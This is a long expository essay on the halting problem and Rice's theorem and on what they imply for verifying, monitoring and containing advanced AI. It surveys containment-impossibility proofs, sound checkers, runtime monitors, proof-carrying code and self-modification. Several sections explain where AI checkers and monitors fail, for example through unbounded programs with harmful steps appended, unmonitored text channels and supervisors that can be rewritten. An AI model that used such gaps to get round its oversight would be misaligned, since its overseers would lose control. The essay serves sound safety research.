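# The halting problem and the limits of verifying arbitrary AI programs

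## What Turing and Rice proved

The halting problem is to decide, from the text of a computer program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. No algorithm solves it for every program. That result grew out of a paper the English mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936, and in 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended it to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Both results belong to computability theory, the branch of logic that studies which problems an algorithm can solve. Some writers on AI safety infer from them that nobody can ever verify or contain an advanced AI system. Others reply that engineers choose which programs to build and don't need to judge every possible one. Both sides appeal to the same theorems, so the exact wording of those theorems matters.

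Turing's original question was a problem in logic called the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an algorithm that would take any statement of first-order logic and decide whether it is universally valid. First-order logic builds statements from "every", "some", "not", "and" and "if", together with symbols for unspecified properties and relations. A statement is universally valid if it is true whatever those symbols stand for. For example, "If some x is related to every y, then every y has some x related to it" is valid. The converse is not valid, because every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the rest. Such an algorithm would have been useful well beyond logic, because a mathematician could write down a theory's axioms and use it to check whether "if these axioms, then this conjecture"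 is valid. In 1930 Hilbert still believed that mathematics contained no unsolvable problems.

Proving that no such algorithm exists required a definition of "algorithm" that covered every method anyone might propose, whereas a positive answer would only have required producing the algorithm.

### Machines that take machines as input

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based his definition of computation on a person calculating on squared paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and scans an endless tape one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing argued that such machines can do everything a human calculator can do by following rules, since a person can distinguish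 only finitely many symbols at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. He admitted that any such argument must ultimately appeal to intuition.

A machine of this kind is a finite table of instructions, so one can write it as a string of letters and then convert the letters into digits. One of Turing's examples, a four-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, becomes a 47-digit number beginning 31332531. Programs are therefore data, so a program can take another program, or itself, as input.

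Turing then gave the full table for a universal machine, a single machine that can run any other machine whose description is on its tape. Programmers now call this an interpreter. The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, in its chapter *Universality and uncomputability* (2019), implements one in about fifteen lines of Python and notes that a universal machine can run machines with far more states than it has.

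### The diagonal argument

A question about an infinite set of inputs is decidable if one algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. The usual modern proof that halting is undecidable takes only a few lines. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents this proof, then asks who deserves the credit for it.

Suppose there is a decider D. Given the text of a program p and an input x, D always finishes, and it outputs "halts" if p halts on x and "runs for ever" if it does not. With D as a subroutine, write a new program G:

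```
G(p):
    if D(p, p) = "halts":
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

Suppose a program D always predicts correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Another program, G, takes a program p, passes it to D as both the program and its input, and then does the opposite of what D predicts. When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "runs for ever". D is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption, so no such D can exist.

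The argument doesn't depend on how D works. The same few lines turn any proposed decider into a specific program, G, that the decider can't handle correctly. A tool that never gives a false answer must therefore fail to answer about its own G, either by running forever or by reporting "don't know".

The name "diagonal" comes from a table with one row for each program and one column for each program's text used as input. G reverses the entries along the diagonal, so G's row would have to differ from itself where it meets G's column. Georg Cantor had used the same technique to show there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

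### How Turing did it

Turing's machines are supposed to run forever, because he wanted them to print the endless binary digits of numbers like π. His paper doesn't use the word "halt" or contain anything like program G. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits and circular if it prints only finitely many, and he proved first that no machine can distinguish descriptions of circle-free machines from descriptions of circular ones.

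Suppose a tester could decide whether any given machine is circle-free. Turing uses it to build a machine H that goes through the whole numbers in order and tests whether each one describes a circle-free machine. When H finds the R-th such machine, it simulates that machine up to its R-th digit and prints that digit. Each stage takes finitely many steps, so H prints digits forever and is itself circle-free. When H reaches its own description, the tester must therefore classify it as circle-free. If H is the twelfth machine on the list, it must then simulate itself up to its twelfth digit, which is the digit it is computing. It never prints that digit, so H is circular, which is a contradiction. Turing knew a more direct proof that flips the digits along the diagonal, but he worried that it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong".

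Turing then proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, say 0. Suppose such a tester existed. Any machine M has variants that print another mark in place of its first zero, its first two zeros, and so on. A searching machine could apply the tester to M and each variant in turn, printing a 0 only when it finds one that never prints 0. The tester could also determine whether the searching machine ever prints 0. If it never does, M must print infinitely many zeros. Doing the same for the digit 1 would reveal whether M is circle-free, which Turing had just shown no machine can determine.

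Turing used this "printing problem" to answer Hilbert. For each machine M, he wrote a formula of first-order logic expressing that a machine following M's instruction table prints a 0 somewhere on its tape. He proved that this formula is provable exactly when M prints a 0. In first-order logic, the provable formulas are the universally valid ones, so an algorithm for the Entscheidungsproblem would also solve the printing problem, which no algorithm can do. Alonzo Church had independently reached the same negative answer slightly earlier in 1936, using a different formal system, the lambda calculus.

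Turing's last step is a reduction, a computable translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. Researchers in this field rely mostly on reductions, because once they know one problem is undecidable, they can prove that another is too by translating the first into it.

The halting formulation came later. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, found the problem, though not the name, in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, who wrote of machines that eventually stop. The phrase "halting problem" first appeared in print in Hartley Rogers's lecture notes of 1957. Rogers had seen the manuscript of Martin Davis's *Computability and Unsolvability*, which was published a year later and which Lucas credits with the wording. Lucas concludes that the halting problem is not among Turing's contributions. Hamkins and Nenu give Turing more credit. They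 note that circle-freeness is a strictly harder problem than halting, so its undecidability alone would not show that halting is undecidable. But the printing and halting problems are easily translated into each other, since a program can be made to stop when it prints the chosen symbol, or to print a new symbol just before it stops. They write that Turing "essentially proved" the result, which seems fair mathematically.

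### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that many other properties of programs are undecidable too. A property is semantic if it depends only on which inputs a program halts on and what it outputs for them. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. In modern terms, Rice's theorem is that no non-trivial semantic property is decidable. This covers "outputs 0 on every input" and "never outputs this forbidden string". Rice worked with the sets of whole numbers that programs can list, but the same reasoning proves both versions.

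The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, in the form found in teaching notes such as Harvey Mudd College's *Rice's Theorem*. Let P be any non-trivial semantic property, and consider a program that loops for ever on every input. Assume that this looping program lacks P. (If it has P, work with the property "lacks P" instead, since a decider for either one is a decider for the other.) Because P is non-trivial, some program q has it. Now take any machine M and input w, and write a new program T that does the following with its own input x:

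1. Simulate M on w, and ignore the result.
2. Then run q on x.

If M halts on w, T always reaches step 2 and behaves exactly like q, so T has P. If M does not halt on w, T never leaves step 1 and behaves like the looping program, which lacks P. Constructing T from M and w only requires editing text, not running T. We could therefore use a decider for P to decide whether M halts on w, by constructing T and applying the decider to its text. Since halting is undecidable, P is too.

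Anyone can check whether a machine has at most 100 states by counting the entries in its table. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this property because it isn't semantic, since adding idle states changes the count without changing what the machine does. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College list this sort of question as structural, along with whether a machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input. The tape question is also decidable, even though it concerns a run and not just the table. A machine confined to 500 squares has only finitely many arrangements of state, position and symbols, so one can run it until it halts, leaves the 500 squares or repeats an arrangement. Some non-semantic questions are still undecidable, such as whether a machine ever enters a particular state, because that state might be the one in which it halts.

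Rice found that undecidable questions remain even in a language in which every program halts. His result covers the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computed by programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins. One such program takes a number n, simulates M on w for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 would require deciding whether M halts on w.

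### A program that nobody can yet judge

Undecidability can look like an artefact of contrived programs such as G. But very short and natural programs are already hard to judge:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

The test in the second line always finishes, because only finitely many pairs of primes could add up to n. The program therefore halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A halting decider would settle the conjecture without any number theory. Computer searches up to 4 × 10^18 have found no counterexample, according to Proof Engine's *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2* (2026). The conjecture has been neither proved nor disproved, according to the blog Explaining Science (2019, page updated November 2026).

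The word "undecidable" doesn't properly apply to a single program such as this one. This program either halts or doesn't, so one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer, though nobody knows which. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle whether the program halts without affecting Turing's theorem.

### What the theorems leave open

Turing and Rice ruled out a single algorithm that is right about all programs. Both noted that their results leave room for proofs about one program or methods that work for a large family of programs. Rice added to his theorem that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". Turing considered the sequence of digits that records which numbers describe circle-free machines. He allowed that, as far as anyone then knew, any given stretch of it might be calculable, but no uniform process would produce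 it all. After enough digits, he wrote, "an essentially new method is necessary".

Proofs about single programs also have a limit. Suppose a fixed set of axioms with no false theorems could prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts". A computer could then decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all the proofs, because one of the two efforts would always succeed. No program can do this, so for every fixed set of axioms with no false theorems, there are programs that run forever but that the axioms cannot prove run forever, though stronger axioms may.

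The difficulty is also one-sided. If a program halts, running it and waiting will confirm that. No general test can confirm that a program never halts, because running such a test alongside the program would decide whether any program halts. An observer can recognise some endless runs, since, as Hamkins and Nenu note, a program caught in a repeating loop eventually returns to an exact earlier configuration. The hard cases never repeat, like the Goldbach program with its ever larger numbers. The printing problem, which is closer to a question about safety, has the same asymmetry. If a program is ever going to print a forbidden symbol, watching it for long enough will show it, but no general method can confirm that a program never will.

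Finally, the theorems assume unlimited memory. A deterministic computer with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input has finitely many configurations, so it must either halt or repeat one and loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle, though deciding it can take an astronomical amount of computation.

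## The case that advanced AI cannot be verified

Writers who apply these theorems to AI mostly reuse the trick in Rice's proof. They take a program whose halting nobody can decide and add something dangerous to the end of it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) does this for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. The proof dates back to a 2016 version of the paper.

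### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a generous assumption. A superintelligence sits in a perfect box, where it can't hurt anyone while experts test it, and the experts must decide whether to let it out. The machine runs a program R, which takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it means blocking it whenever R would harm humans on input D, and letting it run otherwise. Two functions would do the job:

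- Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D harms humans, and "false" if it doesn't.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks R if the answer is "true" and runs R if the answer is "false".

Harm is a checker, an algorithm that reads a program before it runs and classifies it as safe or unsafe. It has to be an exact checker, one that approves every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. To show that no such checker exists, Alfonseca and colleagues write one more program:

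```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, I is its input, and HarmHumans() is an explicit routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. T only computes, in isolation from the world, so it can't harm anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. If Harm worked, applying it to HaltHarm with input T and I would solve the halting problem. So no working Harm exists, which is the paper's Theorem 1.

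They add that Harm would have to simulate R in isolation, since the test must not hurt anyone. The proof doesn't depend on this claim, which isn't obviously true because a checker can analyze code without running it.

Theorem 1 of "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" covers all programs, hardly any of which are superintelligent. Assumption 2 is meant to make the theorem apply to superintelligence. It states that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal machine, that its possible inputs include everything a universal machine can run, and that its language contains at least one operation like HarmHumans(). The paper argues that Corollary 3 then follows, which states that the containment problem is incomputable.

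The weakest step in the argument is the move from R being able to simulate any machine to R doing whatever the simulated machine dictates. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". Such a man could trace HaltHarm by hand to its last line and then stop without harming anyone. The corollary holds if R will execute any program it receives and has HarmHumans() available to it, but being clever enough to execute any program is not sufficient.

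Their practical conclusion is more modest than their title. No single algorithm handles every instance of the problem, but approximate methods remain possible, and in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A checker can err by approving an unsafe program or by rejecting a safe one. A sound checker may make the second kind of error but never the first, and Theorem 1 is compatible with such a checker. A checker that rejects every program is sound, so the hard part is building a sound checker that still approves useful programs.

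Alfonseca and colleagues don't think engineers can avoid the theorem by building only programs simple enough to check. They accept that formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets a stated specification, has worked in areas such as train scheduling, but they say it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. In their view, a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs powerful sensors, a language that can express any algorithm, and the state of the world as its input. That is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from Theorem 1. Critics who say that AI need not be an arbitrary program dispute it.

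Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is another non-trivial property of programs. They acknowledge that the theorem applies to ordinary software too. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use phone apps with confidence. They doubt that the same confidence is justified for a system that learns and adapts, but they concede that computability theory can't settle the question.

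Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, had used the same kind of proof against virus detectors in the 1980s. His counterexample works like program G in the halting proof. It runs the detector on its own text and spreads only if the output is "not a virus". Companies still went on to sell antivirus software. It catches many viruses but misses some and raises false alarms, and Cohen's result means that no update can make it perfect.

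### The busy beaver comparison

To illustrate how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it with a much simpler task, the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed in 1962. The game considers all two-symbol Turing machines with n states that eventually halt when started on a blank tape. The busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most marks on its tape. A related quantity, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps.

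When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, mathematicians had solved the busy beaver problem only for machines with fewer than five states. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the five-state champion in 1989, which leaves 4,098 marks and takes 47,176,870 steps, but mathematicians had not yet ruled out about 40 other machines that might beat it. These machines are far simpler than the AI algorithms in daily use. If nobody can determine whether each of them halts, the argument goes, inspecting a superintelligence for harm must be harder still.

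People have since sorted them. In spring 2024, mxdys, a pseudonymous contributor to the online project bbchallenge.org, released a complete proof written for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof and confirms that the 1989 champion wins. Allen Brady, who had published the proof of the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

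The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. It relies mostly on "deciders", algorithms that each settle a large family of machines. Almost all deciders look for a set of configurations that includes every one the machine visits, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs for ever, so no one has to follow the run. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

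The five-state example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose has been solved and now supports the opposing case, but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state case as unsolved. Solving it would require deciding whether a machine called Antihydra halts, a question that resembles the Collatz conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. Alfonseca and colleagues gave the six-state record as more than 10^18267 marks. A machine that mxdys found in June 2025 leaves more marks than a tower of exponents 10^10^10… whose height is another such tower, whose height is a tower of eight tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) says such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. Blanchard and colleagues note that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle the value for 748 states.

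The busy beaver problem is also harder than an AI developer's task. Researchers have to determine whether every machine of a given size halts, including those hardest to analyze, and nobody designed any of these machines to be easy to understand.

### The regress of verifiers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader case that relies less on the halting problem. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) begins with the old question of who checks the checker. A proof is only as trustworthy as its verifier, which could have made a mistake and so needs a verifier too, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a human being, whose workings nobody can verify. Each extra check raises the probability that the proof is correct, but never to 100%. The same problem applies to software, because verifying a program is a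 kind of proof-checking. He argues that it also applies to AI, since an AI can itself serve as a verifier.

Yampolskiy also proposes a trade-off between capability and control. The more capable and general a system is, the less likely it is that people can predict, control or verify it. He compares this to quantum mechanics, where knowing a particle's position more precisely means knowing its momentum less precisely. The quantum trade-off is an exact inequality, but Yampolskiy offers no measure of capability or control and no proof that more of one means less of the other, so his claim is a conjecture. It also conflates prediction with verification. Programmers can prove that a strong chess program will make only legal moves, even though they can't foresee which moves it will make.

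The regress is real, but it is separate from undecidability, and neither problem makes the other worse. The regress concerns mistakes, whereas Turing's theorem holds even for an ideal computer that never makes any. The regress also applies to questions that are easy to decide, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, because whoever counts the states might miscount.

The chance of a mistake depends on how the proof is checked. A proof assistant such as Coq or Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step of a finished proof. Nobody has to trust the person or AI that found the proof, and other programmers can write a second kernel to check the same proof. The busy beaver proof is 27,274 lines long and imports another 10,553. Blanchard and colleagues note that a reader who trusts Coq needs to check only 121 of these lines, the ones that state the theorem and define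 its terms. Coq experts then reviewed the proof to make sure it didn't exploit a bug in Coq.

Mathematicians can also verify the verifier, at least in part. In *Improved bounds for the smallest 4-chromatic graph of girth six*, Rampone (2026) needed to show that three colours are not enough to colour a certain 64-vertex network so that linked vertices always differ. Independent programs confirmed the network's properties. A checker inside Lean then checked a 219,532-node certificate, and Lean had already checked a proof that this checker is sound.

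Another remaining risk is proving the wrong thing. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, which discusses a wave of AI-generated mathematics, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) expects people to find some bugs in Lean. He sees a bigger problem in the possibility that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem. With AI, the equivalent weak point is the specification, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do, because a proof kernel cannot check whether "harms humans" has been defined correctly.

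Yampolskiy grants that checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He concludes by saying that his own paper is likewise not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is".

### Five kinds of impossibility

Yampolskiy later placed unverifiability in a larger family. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey that appeared in a journal in 2023, sort the known results into five classes by the mechanism behind them:

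- Deduction covers limits on what anyone can prove or decide, such as the theorems of Turing and Rice.
- Indistinguishability covers cases where different inner workings produce the same observations. For example, a person's behaviour doesn't by itself reveal which parts come from preferences and which from faulty planning.
- Induction covers the problem that many models fit any finite set of data.
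- Trade-offs cover sets of goals that nobody can meet all at once, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems.
- Intractability covers problems that are solvable in principle but too expensive in practice.

They classify both unverifiability and the result of Alfonseca and colleagues under deduction, as corollaries of Rice's theorem. This classification fits Alfonseca and colleagues' result well but fits the regress badly, since Rice's theorem has nothing to do with fallible checkers.

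In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding "under degenerate conditions", and note that the same proof would imply that people can't control themselves. They conclude that nobody can obtain a 100% guarantee of safety but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and they leave open how strong a guarantee is enough.

Yampolskiy argues that no attainable level of verification will be enough. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* gathers arguments from many fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and in interviews in 2025 he was still urging developers not to build superintelligence. Whether a lack of certainty justifies not building it depends on how large the remaining risk is and how bad the outcome would be, and computability theory does not provide either estimate.

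### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether an algorithm could tell in advance if an AI verified to have a safety property would still have it after changing its own code.

He represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). What the next version does may depend only on what x does, and not on how someone wrote it. Let P be a semantic safety property. The theorem concerns the programs whose status Φ leaves unchanged, meaning that x and Φ(x) both have P or both lack it. Assume two things:

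1. The program that loops for ever lacks P, and so does its next version.
2. At least one program with P has a next version without it.

Then "Φ leaves my status unchanged" is a semantic property. The looping program has it and the program in the second assumption lacks it, so it is non-trivial and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system of this kind, whether the next change will preserve its status.

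Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even given that the current one is. His own example is a counterexample. In it, "safe" means halting on every input, and every modification produces a program that halts on no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules. For example, suppose "safe" means halting on input 0, and the next version treats each input n as the old version treated n + 1. The next version is then safe exactly when the old version halts on 1, and knowing that the old version halts on 0 doesn't help decide that.

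He also applies the theorem to AI systems that supervise one another. If every supervisor is a general, self-modifying AI, the theorem applies at each level, and the top supervisor has nothing supervising it. Unlike Yampolskiy's regress, this one involves undecidability. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor would not be enough, because it sees only a limited window of behaviour and a system can misbehave outside that window. This is true of a supervisor that only tests outputs on a finite set of inputs. But a proof checker reads the code together with a proof about it, which can cover every input, and the checker doesn't need to modify itself.

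He discusses requiring an AI to supply such proofs. He says the AI would then have to stop after each change and wait, and forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. He claims only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they will become unsafe.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has a different reason for thinking that AI will be unpredictable. In the 1980s he proposed that many systems with very simple rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that the fastest way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step.

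His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all update at once. In the one he numbered rule 110, each cell holds 0 or 1. A cell holding 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. A cell holding 1 keeps it, unless both neighbours also hold 1, in which case it changes to 0. Starting from a single 1, the first few rows are:

```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
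```

Rule 110 produces a pattern that never becomes simple. With a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting its pattern would also be a shortcut for predicting every program.

In essays on AI since 2023, Wolfram has argued that a capable AI will do irreducible computation, so people won't be able to foresee everything it does, and any fixed set of rules they impose on it will have unexpected consequences. They could insist on an AI simple enough to predict, but it would be much less useful.

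Irreducibility is a weaker obstacle than undecidability. Anyone can find the state of rule 110 after a million steps by running it for a million steps, so the question is decidable. Irreducibility means only that there is no faster way to get the answer. Undecidable questions about rule 110 concern what happens over unlimited time, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear.

Irreducibility also applies to exact prediction, but people often want much less than that. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office. Nobody can predict a molecule's path beyond a few collisions, but the room's temperature and pressure are easy to predict.

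Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on Wolfram's 256 simplest automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail in each block, and looked for a rule that correctly predicts what is left. They succeeded with 240. In rule 146, which looks random, they counted a block of three cells as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow a very simple rule under which runs of 1s shrink steadily from both ends. They found no such rule for the other 16, including rule 30, one of the most random-looking, and they don't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper.

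Their evidence is incomplete because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, and they call the predictable feature they found in it "trivial": the string 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. That result has little value for physics, but it is close to what one would want for safety, a guarantee that a forbidden pattern will never appear in a system that can run any program. The proof is also short, since only 128 strings of seven cells exist and none of them produces 01010 in one step. It is unclear whether "harms humans" could ever be reduced to something so easy to check.

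Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, combine irreducibility with undecidability and conclude that perfect alignment with human values is mathematically impossible. They propose living with misalignment by running many AI agents with different goals, so that no single one dominates. To explore this, they staged ten ethical debates among chatbots, totalling 1,029 comments, and instructed some participants to provoke the others. Openly available models changed their opinions often, while proprietary ones mostly kept theirs. The researchers take the greater diversity of the open models as a sign of resilience. But they measured opinions, tone and range of topics rather than resilience directly, and a chatbot that is easily persuaded could equally be a liability.

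## The case that safe programs can be chosen

Press coverage in early 2021 often presented the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues as proof that nobody can build a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge University, replied that February with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. No algorithm can judge every program, but engineers only have to judge the one they are building. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement.

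This distinction between all programs and one program doesn't settle the matter by itself. A universal machine is one program, yet no algorithm can determine for every input whether it halts. If an AI can run any program it receives, predicting whether it will halt on every input therefore requires solving the halting problem. Assumption 2 of Alfonseca and colleagues describes such an AI, which can also perform a harmful operation.

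CSER responds to Assumption 2 that engineers can build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so even an AI that surpasses humans at all of them wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs. This is plausible but unproven, and developers already build AI agents that write and run their own code. CSER also claims that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But the Goldbach program is only a few lines long, and someone searching for a counterexample could write it without trying to make it unpredictable. A programmer who doesn't need an unlimited search can add a step limit, which guarantees that the program halts.

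### What the impossibility proof needs

"No algorithm judges all programs" implies "nobody can contain this system" only under three conditions:

- The system runs whatever program it receives and can do harm when that program tells it to, as in Assumption 2.
- The verdict has to come before the program runs.
- The checker has to approve every harmless program as well as reject every harmful one.

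HaltHarm, the program that runs T and then harms people, stops being a problem if any one of these conditions fails. If the system accepts T only with a step limit, anyone can run T in isolation up to that limit and see whether it finishes. If the verdict can wait, a monitor can let T run and block any call to HarmHumans(). If the checker may reject harmless programs, it can reject every program that contains that call, including those in which T never halts. This last method is sound only if programs have no other way to do harm, which is a large assumption for real programs.

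### Checkers that reject some safe programs

Linux uses a checker that is meant to be sound. Its eBPF facility lets programmers load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access could compromise the whole machine. Before such a program runs, a verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks the range of values each variable could hold. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is permitted and that the program finishes. It also rejects any program it can't finish analysing within a million instructions. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code to get it accepted. Undecidability isn't the obstacle here, but the regress of verifiers still matters, because researchers have found bugs in the verifier that let attackers take over a machine.

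In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out how much permitted language-model output a sound checker must block. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings and assume that the model can produce any finite string. An exact checker is then possible if and only if the policy is decidable. Under an undecidable policy, any sound checker must block infinitely many permitted strings, because if it blocked only finitely many, adding those strings as exceptions would make it exact.

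A checker can be wrong on infinitely many outputs and still rarely make a mistake. For any probability distribution over outputs and any δ > 0, some finite set U contains more than 1 − δ of the probability. A checker that passes the permitted members of U and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output with probability below δ. But building this checker requires knowing which members of U are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can determine this for every U.

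Low average error is also poor protection against attackers. Suppose attackers make a fraction α of all requests, get a forbidden output past the checker with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ with each success. The expected loss per request is at least ασλ, however accurate the checker is in ordinary use. With a sound checker, σ is zero, which is a good reason to accept some false alarms.

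Restricting the programming language can reduce those false alarms. If every program halts within a number of steps computable from its text, then running it in isolation shows whether it takes a listed harmful action on a given input. Amer and colleagues point out that rules about a program's format don't help unless they also limit what it can compute. Rice's result on primitive recursive functions shows that guaranteed halting still isn't enough to decide whether a program avoids such actions on every input.

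Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s, makes the supplier of a program responsible for proving it safe. The recipient publishes a safety policy, the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient runs a small proof checker. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker only decides whether the given proof is valid. It rejects even a safe program if the program arrives without a valid proof.

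Engineers could apply the same rule to an AI that rewrites itself, keeping the old version in place until the checker accepts a proof for the new one. This scheme doesn't need a general method for predicting which changes preserve safety, which Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out, but it does need a checker that the AI can't rewrite. In the discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro recommends this arrangement for any untrusted AI. The AI supplies code or designs with proofs, and a trusted system checks the proofs with little computation before anyone uses the code or designs.

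### Watching a program run

A runtime monitor doesn't need to predict what a program will do. Amer and colleagues consider a program with a fixed set of possible actions, some of which are listed as harmful. Before each action, the monitor checks the list and stops the program if the action is on it. This monitor is exact, because it prevents every listed action and never interrupts a run that contains none. No checker that reads the program's text in advance can do the same for all programs. The method works only if the monitor can see and stop every action and someone has listed the harmful ones.

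A monitor that can only stop a program is also limited to enforcing rules of the form "never do this". It can prevent an autopilot from opening a fuel valve in flight, but it can't make the autopilot land the plane.

Text is harder to monitor. Sending a message or writing a file is an ordinary action, and any harm depends on the contents. If the rule forbids texts according to what they do when a computer runs them, the monitor has to answer the same undecidable question as a checker before the text is delivered. When a computer runs the delivered text, a second monitor on that computer can still block listed actions, but a human reader has no such monitor. Amer and colleagues prove that whether a message is harmful is undecidable for an idealised recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly and has unlimited time and memory, but they add that this "is not a theorem about persuasion".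 A ban on particular phrases is decidable, but anyone can get round it by rephrasing.

An exact guarantee is therefore much easier to get for an AI agent's payments or system commands than for its advice.

### Building from parts that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding arbitrary programs altogether. Engineers would start with a finite set of components they have proved safe and combine them using only operations that preserve safety. Every system built this way is also safe, which gives an infinite family of certified systems.

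Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and pass each result to a "judge", a program that returns "true" for acceptable outputs, but this is impractical for large L. Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge on each output as it appears and substitute a harmless dummy output whenever the judge returns "false". The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

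Loops can break the guarantee. A chatbot stops after a fixed number of steps, but an agent calls the same model repeatedly, and that outer loop may never end. A judge that approves each output separately hasn't approved the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that eventually forces the system into a final state, or a utility U = R − C(t), where R is the system's reward and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any reward. The counter guarantees halting, but the utility function does so only if the system maximises U, and whether a system pursues the goal its designers specified is what they set out to determine.

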